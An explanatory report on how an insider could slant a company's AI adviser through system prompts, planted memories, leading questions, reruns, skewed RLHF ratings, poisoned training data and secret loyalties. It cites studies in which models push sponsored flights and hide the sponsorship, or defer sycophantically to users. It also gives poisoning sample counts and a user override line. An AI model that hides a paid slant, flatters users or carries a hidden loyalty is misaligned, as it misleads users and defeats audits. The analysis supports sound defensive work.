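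The system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, did not mention Musk. For controversial questions, it called for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that the model had linked being an xAI product with xAI's owner, and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI similarly explained that, when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. In the meantime, the company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

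A reviewer who read Grok's prompt in July would therefore have found nothing wrong with it, even though the answers were slanted. If xAI's account is right, nobody steered Grok 4. But a company's AI adviser whose prompt describes it as the procurement department's assistant might search for the procurement manager's views in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Publishing the prompts was also an incomplete remedy. When xAI blamed antisemitic posts that month on a particular passage in its instructions, Willison could not find the passage in the published history. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and suggested that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An auditor at the pump manufacturer should likewise ask for the prompt the adviser is running, which may differ from the one in the approval file.

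### Sponsored flights

We can't tell from the Grok episodes how often a hidden instruction changes a recommendation, but research on advertising gives some idea, because a sponsor wants much the same thing as the procurement manager.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring a few sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

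Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference. Any sentence with roughly the same meaning may have the same effect, so an auditor can't look for a specific phrase.

In a second test the user had already chosen a cheaper airline and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least sometimes. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. The slant came from what the models emphasized and left out. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the user's choice about 95% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did that, but when it mentioned the flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. Across all models and conditions, the models concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

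That last figure is less reliable than the others because a language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same set of replies, two each found concealment in about a third of the replies, and the other found it in 5%.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two OpenAI models. In 100 trials per model, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message and ran the test again.

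| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The fall in the last row is large and doesn't depend much on the judge, but the starting rate does. On the same replies from the open-weight models, the starting rate was 65% and 71% under the other two judges.

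The paper's title credits the table, but the most effective request also includes a rule for how to choose. The rule about the cheapest flight alone brought the rate down to 2.4% for the open-weight models. The paper doesn't test the table without the rule. The table may well help, since it puts the two prices side by side, but most of the reduction could come from the user saying what matters.

These results also suggest that the system prompt does not always take precedence. Users overrode it easily here, probably because it only suggested favoring the sponsors, while the users gave a definite order. Corrections by the company were less effective. On GPT-4o, an instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than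 90% of the time despite such an instruction. A company that adds a line about impartiality to its adviser's prompt should test whether it works.

In the harsher payday-loan test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 0% to 1% of trials. Maier and colleagues counted promotion in 958 of 1,000 trials with the open-weight models and in all 200 with the OpenAI models. They counted by searching for the lenders' names and related phrases, so the totals include any answer that warned against the lenders. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, though 30 replies are too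 few to establish that. Even so, most of these models made a recommendation that would probably hurt the user, so they seem likely to follow an instruction to favor a respectable maker of castings.

### From flights to castings

A model has less reason to resist the instruction in the supplier case than in the flight case. The sponsored flight cost more and had no advantage over flights with comparable schedules. North is more punctual, so an adviser that favours it can give true and relevant reasons. The word "sponsor" also signalled a conflict of interest, which an instruction about punctuality does not.

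Models also respond to how wealthy the user seems. On average, the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When Maier and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 exact figures, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points. This may not apply to companies, but a reviewer of the adviser's prompt should read the background description of the business as carefully as the instructions, because a description that makes the manufacturer sound rich may lead the adviser to recommend the more expensive supplier.

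The remedy carries over less well to the manufacturer, because the manager asks the question there and may not want a fair answer, as the person asking did in the flight tests. The committee would have to demand the table from her or ask for it themselves, and someone would still have to choose the rows. A table with one row for price and three for different aspects of delivery isn't neutral, even if every number in it is correct. Asking for "the cheapest acceptable" option doesn't settle the choice either until the committee has decided how late a casting may arrive. Making that decision before anyone consults the adviser would probably help more than the table, because an instruction hidden in the prompt would then have much less influence on the answer.

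### Notes that outlast the conversation

An assistant's memory works like a small system prompt for one person or one team. The user writes some of the notes deliberately, and the assistant saves others from passing remarks. The model generally can't tell whether a note reflects the user's own preference or one that somebody else wanted the user to have.

Marketers already take advantage of this. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on 60 days of email traffic in which its security researchers had looked at links to AI assistants. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a lasting preference for the company in the assistant's memory. Typically, a web page had a button that offered to summarize the page. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company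 as a trusted source. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, including one that sold security products. Free software tools had made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft counted attempts, and its figures don't show how many succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

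Its example closely resembles the supplier case. A fictional finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog post in August and forgets about it. Weeks later, in September, he asks an assistant to compare cloud-computing vendors, gets a strong recommendation for one and signs a contract worth millions. Much of the harm comes from the delay, because anyone looking into the recommendation would be unlikely to think of the earlier click.

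These companies were outsiders who needed a trick to reach the memory. An insider who shares a workspace with the committee may be able to save a note to the memory directly. The procurement manager might write that the company's priority is to avoid production stoppages, which may be true, or at least something a director once said. The adviser would apply that priority to the castings as though the committee had asked it to. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links that contain memory-related words, which makes sense against marketers but wouldn't find a note that a colleague typed in.

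It also advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognize, and ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation. Reviewing the memories takes little effort and is worth doing where users can see them. The explanation is less reliable, because an adviser can defend North with good reasons about punctuality without mentioning the note that made it give punctuality so much weight.

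### Asking for the answer one wants

The manager may have no access to the prompt or the memory, but she still words the question, and a small change in wording can change how the AI responds. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support" and left the rest of his question alone, Grok 4 ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table, even though he had still asked for a one-word answer. This seems to have happened because the new wording no longer asked for the chatbot's own opinion.

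In the supplier case, the manager could ask the adviser about the risks of moving to South but not about the risks of North. The adviser may answer accurately, but the memo becomes slanted if it gives the answer without the question, because a list of South's risks then reads like an assessment of both firms.

She can also just say what she thinks and rely on the model's sycophancy, which comes partly from training. Human raters often prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model trained on their ratings learns to give such answers. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) tested four models from 2025 for sycophancy by giving them three business decision scenarios, each with a flawed premise.

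The mildest flaw was a nonsensical goal: a product meant to relieve loneliness around the world had to reach "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the goal and planned around it. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. The second flaw was an arithmetically impossible requirement that half of one product's customers switch to another while sales of the first stayed at 100%. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to comply by redefining the goals, and DeepSeek accepted the requirement. The third flaw was an order to invent the cause of an accident for a report to a customer, which every model except DeepSeek refused.

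With one scenario for each kind of flaw, the test can't establish which model is most independent, and newer models may behave differently. The results are still suggestive, because fewer models objected as the premise became less obviously wrong. North is a reasonable choice, so a manager's preference for it gives the model nothing to refuse. The test also used orders from above, which a model might follow out of obedience. Somebody who only reveals her opinion is asking for less, and the model's agreement may look more independent.

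Vague wording also helps the manager. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had Gemini answer 30 business problems in three versions, from vague to fully specified, and a second model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Clearing up the vague points raised the rating for keeping to the stated constraints from 3.2 to 4.5 but made no significant difference to how practical the advice seemed. The second model's practicality ratings did not reliably match those of human managers, partly because both rated nearly every answer highly. If the manager asks for the "most dependable partner" without defining "dependable", the committee may get advice that rests on the model's guess but still looks ready to carry out.

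### Ten runs and one memo

An insider can get the memo she wants from an unaltered AI adviser by asking a neutral question repeatedly, because the answers can vary. Willison and another user each asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Willison got "Israel" and the other user got "Palestine", so either could have published a genuine screenshot of Grok 4 taking a side.

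Suppose the adviser recommends South in 70% of runs and North in 30%. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten recommend South is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.028. The chance of at least one recommendation for North is therefore about 97%. In general, for an adviser that backs North with probability p, the chance of at least one such answer in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

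| How often the adviser backs North | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

At 30% she would need between three and four runs on average, which might take her five minutes. Rerunning also combines well with the other methods, as the table shows. If a line in the prompt or a few extra documents raise North's share from 30% to 50%, her chance of getting North at least once in three runs rises from 66% to 88%, and she leaves fewer discarded answers behind.

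Repeating the question and reporting only the preferred answer destroys most of the value of the advice. Suppose the adviser would back North in 80% of runs if North were the better choice, and in 30% if South were. An undecided committee that sees one honest run favoring North should raise its confidence in North from 50% to 73%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73. Now suppose the manager runs the question up to ten times and reports the first answer for North, in a memo identical to the one for a single run. She would almost certainly get such an answer if North were better, but she would also get one 97% of the time if South were. A committee that knew this should raise its confidence only to 1 / (1 + 0.97), or about 51%.

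The calculation assumes that the answers vary independently. Some companies set their software to choose the most likely words every time, so ten identical questions may produce ten nearly identical answers. The manager can avoid this by rephrasing the question, which may also retrieve different passages from the corpus. Answers within one long conversation aren't independent either. If she objects to each answer that favors South, she shows the model what she wants, and it may favor North out of sycophancy sooner than the table suggests.

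Even if she gets ten answers and all of them recommend South, some will be hesitant and some will say more about South's faults. By reporting the most hesitant one, she may be able to make a narrow recommendation look like a tie.

An auditor who tests the adviser afterwards will find nothing wrong with it, because nobody has changed it and the answer in the memo is genuine. Only the other nine answers, if a log still holds them, would show that someone had selected this one. Even a complete log can be misread, because people have good reasons to ask again, for instance when the first answer was too long or had misread a file. The stopping point reveals selection, since a person who wants a better draft might stop after any clear answer, while someone who wants North keeps asking until the adviser recommends it. A committee can avoid having to judge why someone stopped by fixing the number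 of runs in advance and asking for the count, so that it reads "South seven times, North three".

Accountants call a slower version of this opinion shopping. A company that dislikes its auditor's view of some doubtful revenue looks for another firm that will accept the revenue, then shows investors the clean opinion but not the earlier refusal. To expose such refusals, US securities rules require a listed company that changes auditors to disclose recent disagreements with the old firm and whether it consulted the new one beforehand on a disputed point. The departing auditor must also state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

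A second auditor is a better check than a second run of the adviser. The second firm may genuinely disagree with the first, and it signs its name and can lose its reputation or be sued. A second run adds no new judgment because it only draws another answer from the same system. Shopping for an auditor is also expensive, takes months and leaves behind a firm that knows it refused. The manager can easily discard an answer recommending South, and unless the company has kept the log, nobody else will know that the adviser gave it.

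## Shaping the model through fine-tuning and feedback

Unlike repeating a question, fine-tuning changes the adviser itself, so it affects everyone who uses it, including people who word their questions carefully and check every document it cites. A company can fine-tune on example answers, ratings of paired answers, or both, one after the other.

### Who supplies the examples and the ratings

Training on example answers makes the model more likely to produce each next word of the replies the company chose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this step mainly teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in the right format. At the pump manufacturer, the examples about suppliers would naturally come from procurement, which has years of supplier memos and its own view of which ones are good. A curator decides which memos go into the training file,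 and an engineer runs the training.

A model trained on ratings learns from judgments of whole answers, including which kinds to avoid, rather than by imitating a single text. Engineers call the usual version reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, it carries over to new subjects far better than training on examples does, but costs more. The raters may be employees, hired contractors, or users whom the software occasionally asks to choose between two drafts. Somebody also writes the guidelines that define "better" for the raters. If the guidelines put punctuality first, raters with no opinion about North will rate answers that favour it higher, and the manager doesn't have to rate anything herself.

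In the simplest case, a model trained on example answers reproduces their proportions. If 55% of the examples recommend North, the model that fits them best recommends North 55% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely words, the model could recommend North nearly every time. Ratings can magnify a small majority during training itself.

### A tenth of the ratings

Companies that use RLHF first train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a numerical score, or reward. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

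P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards and e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, and if the share of raters who prefer A is known, the formula can be turned around to find the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The training then looks for a model whose answers earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. A language model that chases the scores too far starts to produce answers that score well and serve people badly, which Lambert calls over-optimization. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

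new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

The number β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. A small β lets the model change a lot.

Suppose the company collects 1,000 ratings, each comparing an answer that recommends North with one that recommends South. Colleagues supply 900 and split evenly. The procurement manager supplies the other 100 and always chooses North. Raters therefore choose North 550 times out of 1,000, or 55%, and the reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the gap divided by β is about 2, and e² is about 7.4. If the original model was equally likely to recommend either supplier, the trained model is about 7.4 times as likely to recommend North as South, so it picks North about 88% of the time.

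The manager moved the ratings by five points and the model by 38 points. The table shows how the result depends on her share of the ratings and on the penalty.

| Manager's share of the ratings | Measured preference for North | Model picks North, penalty 0.5 | Model picks North, penalty 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 51% | 55% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
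| 20% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The formula gives the same result whether or not the raters are honest. If 55% of honest raters had preferred North, the model would also have picked North 88% of the time, and a committee member could not tell from its answers that the raters were nearly tied. At a penalty strength of 1, the model would pick North 55% of the time, as often as the raters did.

Some companies skip the reward model and train directly on the rated pairs, using a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this method from the same solution, so in theory the magnification remains.

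### What would weaken the effect

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the 55% exactly and that training runs until it reaches the best trade-off, though real training often stops earlier. It also assumes that the paired answers differ only in the supplier they recommend. Real pairs also differ in length, tone and detail, so some of the ratings will reflect those differences. If both answers recommend South, the manager can't favor North by choosing between them.

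The result also depends on the original model. If it recommends South in 70% of runs, the same ratings bring North to 76% instead of 88%. And if 60% of the colleagues' ratings favour South, the manager's ratings raise North only from about 2% of runs to 17%. That might still be enough for someone willing to repeat the question, since ten runs would produce at least one recommendation of North 84% of the time, compared with 16% without her ratings.

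The tenth in this example is a share of the ratings on one comparison. A manager who supplies 1% of all the company's ratings could easily supply a tenth of those about castings.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested slanted ratings on a real language model. To promote or disparage one of six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, they added slanted pairs to two public collections of ratings, in amounts equal to 1% to 5% of the original data. They also added slanted answers to the example data. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model chose the best, and the language model was trained on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the model's top-ranked answers praised the chosen name on at least 95% of the test questions in 10 of the 12 attempts at promotion. Disparagement was harder, and in five of the 12 attempts the top-ranked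 answers disparaged the name on 3% or less of the questions. The slanted data did not noticeably change the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

Such a strong effect would probably expose the manager. The model in these tests often praised the chosen name in answers to unrelated questions, and colleagues would notice an adviser that recommended North when asked about parental leave. The model was also small and old by current standards. Baumgärtner and colleagues also had an untouched reward model choose among the slanted model's answers, and it picked few of the promotional ones until they were in the majority. The researchers therefore suggest taking the examples and the ratings from different sources. If procurement writes the example answers about suppliers, people outside procurement should rate them.

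### Raters who exaggerate

In the worked example, the manager gained influence by being more consistent than her colleagues. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who choose their ratings to get the model they want. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. They prove that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group as a whole. The worst-case proof uses a constructed example, so it doesn't show how much damage a typical rater could do.

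Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the benefit that the best model would bring the group, or a tenth with ten raters. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form they use, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. A plain majority vote between North and South is strategyproof, but the committee could also split the order or ask for new bids, and the company will use the same model for many other questions.

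They propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and training on the median. Under some technical assumptions, this is approximately strategyproof, and the incentive to misreport shrinks as each rater supplies more ratings. Suppose the manager is one of ten raters and the other nine are undecided. Their reward gaps are all close to zero, so the median is too, and her 100 ratings for North have almost no effect. But an even split can also mean that five colleagues firmly favor North and five firmly favor South. If the manager is the eleventh rater, the median then favors North, and the method does not protect the company.

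*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that ordinary training approaches a strategyproof voting rule if raters can change only which answer they choose, not how consistently they choose it. Raters benefit from exaggerating when other raters choose inconsistently.

These results all concern misreporting. If the manager sincerely thinks North is better every time, her ratings are truthful, and strategyproofness gives no grounds for discounting them. Letting someone with a relative at North rate answers about North creates an ordinary conflict of interest, which the company has to address before rating begins.

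### How little poisoned data has been enough

Before a company fine-tunes a model, the vendor has pretrained it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents for every model size they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would need to control some percentage of the text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The behaviour in this experiment was harmless: the model wrote gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but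 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests if a cue was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

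This seems to contradict the worked example, in which the manager's share of the ratings decided the outcome. The likely explanation is that no clean example showed the model complying or refusing when the cue was present, so none contradicted the poisoned ones. But the 900 ratings from colleagues are about the same question as the manager's 100. If that's right, a reviewer should count training examples by subject as well as in total. For example, if a file of 20,000 examples includes 60 about choosing suppliers and the manager wrote 50 of those, she wrote only 0.25% of the file but 83% of the examples about suppliers.

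Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, so a company should examine the complete training set as well as each contribution to it.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is also very different from a mild preference for one supplier. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment closer to the supplier case in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained small models on text that included short passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. Then they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company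 than to the same statement with the names swapped.

When the slanted passages made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, this share rose by 19 to 21 percentage points, from slightly above 50%. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it still rose by 11 points when the passages made up only 0.001% of the text. But the effect mostly disappeared once Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean examples. In the two largest models, a rise of only one to three points remained at the 0.1% level.

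That fading is the main difference between pretraining and a company's own fine-tuning. Text that an outsider plants on the web has to survive the vendor's filters and all its later training. The company's fine-tuning usually comes last, so there may be no further training to weaken the slant. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but a company that suspects nothing has little reason to pay for more training.

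The procurement manager also has easier access to the training data. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get poisoned documents into the training data than to produce enough of them. She doesn't have this difficulty, because somebody will probably ask her for examples. Anthropic also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. This advantage is greater inside a company, because two people could read 60 examples about suppliers in an afternoon, while a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read.

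### Secret loyalty

A slant toward North is modest, and researchers also worry about models that serve somebody more generally. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term "principal" for the person or organization that benefits. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, defines a model as having a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties.

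Each part of the definition excludes some cases. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions, but this was not a secret loyalty if, as xAI said, nobody intended it. A model's loyalty is also not secret if the company openly instructs it to prefer the company's own subsidiaries. The requirement that the loyalty be to a specific actor matters most in the supplier case. If the manager's examples teach the adviser to value punctuality, it will stop favouring North once North starts delivering late, whereas an adviser taught to favour North itself will continue. Both are steering, but only the preference for North itself is a secret loyalty. The manager may not know which preference she has produced, because the same examples can teach either.

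Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates, from a single narrow cue to every conversation, where the model constantly looks for chances to act on it. Action breadth describes what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would help the principal most. An adviser that favours North when somebody compares castings suppliers, and does nothing else for North, is narrow on both. An adviser that is broad on both might also soften a complaint about North in a summary of the week's emails, or suggest a meeting date when North's strongest critic is away, even if nobody trained it to do either.

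Researchers have already produced models with narrow loyalties in the laboratory. According to the research agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can produce broad loyalties with current methods. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf, but expected that this might soon change. Models have improved quickly since then, so the judgment may already be out of date.

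Banerjee and Aarne write about attacks on the most advanced models, and they list insiders among the likely attackers, alongside states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. They regard a general ideological slant as the least worrying form of subversion, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Those evaluations would help the pump manufacturer less, since they include plenty of questions about politics but none about North and South. The company would have to write its own. The manager also doesn't need a sophisticated attack, because a slight bias on one subject could decide the contract.

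Kwon and colleagues point out that a loyalty, unlike misbehaviour that emerges from training by accident, always has a principal who benefits, so defenders can look for one. Investigators of a government's AI system might have to consider hundreds of possible principals, while at a manufacturer the plausible ones are perhaps a dozen suppliers and the managers who deal with them. The research agenda also recommends that AI developers trust nobody by default with access to the training process, including executives. That seems sensible for other companies too, since a senior manager can often get training examples added just by asking.

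### Why an insider might choose another route

Many companies never fine-tune a model. They adapt a vendor's model with a system prompt and a corpus, which is cheaper and lets them correct mistakes the same day. At such a company, the manager cannot use any of the attacks in this section, although the model might still have a slant that the vendor put there.

Where a company does fine-tune, the method is slow and imprecise. The manager would have to supply her examples or ratings months before the committee meets, without knowing exactly which question it will ask. An engineer may drop half of them as duplicates. The manager may also be unable to test the finished model before her colleagues use it. By contrast, she can change a sentence in the prompt in a minute and see the result at once. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an insider who wants to influence a long series of decisions, such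 as every castings contract for the next three years.

Even then, the slant may not last. It exists in the weights of one model, and when the company moves to a newer model, that model starts from weights the manager never touched. But the company will probably want the new adviser to write in the same house style, and the easiest way to get that is to train it on the old files. The slant could then return without further tampering. It could also return if the old adviser writes the training examples for the new one. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a model was trained on slanted examples to promote an invented organization, and a second model trained on the first one's answers promoted the organization too.

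Fine-tuning also leaves better evidence than most other ways of steering an adviser. A company that keeps the training file can read each example and, with decent records, see who supplied it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checks of the training data identified poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the set, though less precisely as that share fell. Ratings can be just as revealing if the company stores them by rater. An undecided rater would choose North 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the manager's 100 out of 100 would stand out to anyone who sorted the ratings by person. She could reply that she thinks North is better, and no one could disprove that from the ratings.

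## How slanted advice changes a decision

A slant in an AI adviser's files, prompt or weights does no harm until somebody acts on the advice. Long before AI, economists were studying how people respond to advice from someone with a stake in the decision, because managers have always depended on better-informed colleagues who have interests of their own.

### Colleagues with a stake

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), use the term "influence costs" for what an organization loses when its members try to sway decisions for their private benefit. The term covers the lobbying itself, the bad decisions that result when lobbying works, and whatever the organization does to control it. At the pump manufacturer, these would include the procurement manager's time, a contract with the wrong supplier, and the approval forms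 added because of earlier attempts.

Milgrom and Roberts argue that influence costs arise when people at the centre can use their discretion, so a company can reduce these costs by allowing less discretion. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, takes up their argument that rigid practices can be the best choice even when they look inefficient. Always choosing the cheapest supplier with audited accounts would be a crude rule, but no memo could change the outcome. Powell also considers whether complex decisions are easier to influence. If they are, a choice that depends on price, punctuality and several kinds of risk is vulnerable to slanted advice.

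AI advisers probably make it easier to influence a decision. A persuasive report on North might take the manager a fortnight to write, while a sentence in the system prompt takes her a minute, and people usually do more of something when it gets easier. Colleagues may also object less, because they can read a report and argue with it but may not see the system prompt.

### What silence gives away

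A reader who knows that an adviser has an interest can learn from what the adviser leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters.

Suppose suppliers have quality grades from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each supplier can show or withhold a certificate of its grade. If buyers assume that a supplier who withholds its certificate is average, at 5.5, every supplier with a 6 or better will show its certificate. Only grades 1 to 5 are then withheld, and their average is 3, so suppliers with a 4 or 5 also gain by showing theirs. The same reasoning repeats until only the supplier with a 1 has no reason to show its grade, and buyers can infer that any supplier who withholds its certificate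 has a 1.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one he heard. A two-page memo similarly has room for only a few points. If the manager signs a memo with five points in North's favour, a reader who knows her views can assume that any point she left out was no stronger than the weakest of the five.

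As Milgrom acknowledged, the result about full disclosure rests on the strong assumption that the buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know." The committee can't check that. If the memo doesn't mention an inspection of North's foundry, the manager may have left it out, or nobody may have inspected the foundry. Because some omissions are innocent, the committee can't treat every one as a sign of bad news, and the manager can hide bad news among the facts that nobody collected. The committee can still be wary of her and ask about what the memo doesn't mention.

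### A prosecutor who never lies

Wariness doesn't fully protect the committee either. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described a prosecutor who persuades a perfectly rational judge without lying or hiding a result. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and convicts only if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result.

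With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven:

chance of an incriminating result = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance of guilt after such a result = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The judge has reasoned correctly but gained nothing from the investigation. Following it produces the wrong verdict in 30% of cases, because it convicts innocent people, and acquitting everyone would have the same error rate, because it frees the guilty.

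The procurement manager is in a similar position if she decides what the adviser will compare. If the committee gives North a 30% chance of being the better supplier, she could design a true comparison that favors North whenever the facts allow. The committee could then reasonably choose North 60% of the time.

### Taking away the reason for doubt

Milgrom's buyer and the judge both know who chose the evidence. These models don't cover AI, but I infer from them that a steered adviser does more damage than an open advocate, because the committee doesn't know there is an interest to correct for.

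If the committee thinks the adviser is neutral, it has no reason to assume that a missing fact about North is a bad one. It will probably treat the adviser's five points as a fair sample of the evidence rather than the best five. The 60% limit also no longer applies, because it depends on the judge knowing that the investigation incriminates some innocent people and being unwilling to convict if it incriminated any more. A committee that believes the adviser is accurate would accept its recommendation of North every time, and the manager would be limited only by the risk that someone notices the adviser never recommends anyone else.

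Some experiments suggest that people resist persuasion less when they think they are dealing with AI, although not necessarily because they consider it neutral. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued for the opposite view. People who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. They seem to have thought arguing was pointless because a chatbot's position is fixed. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI.

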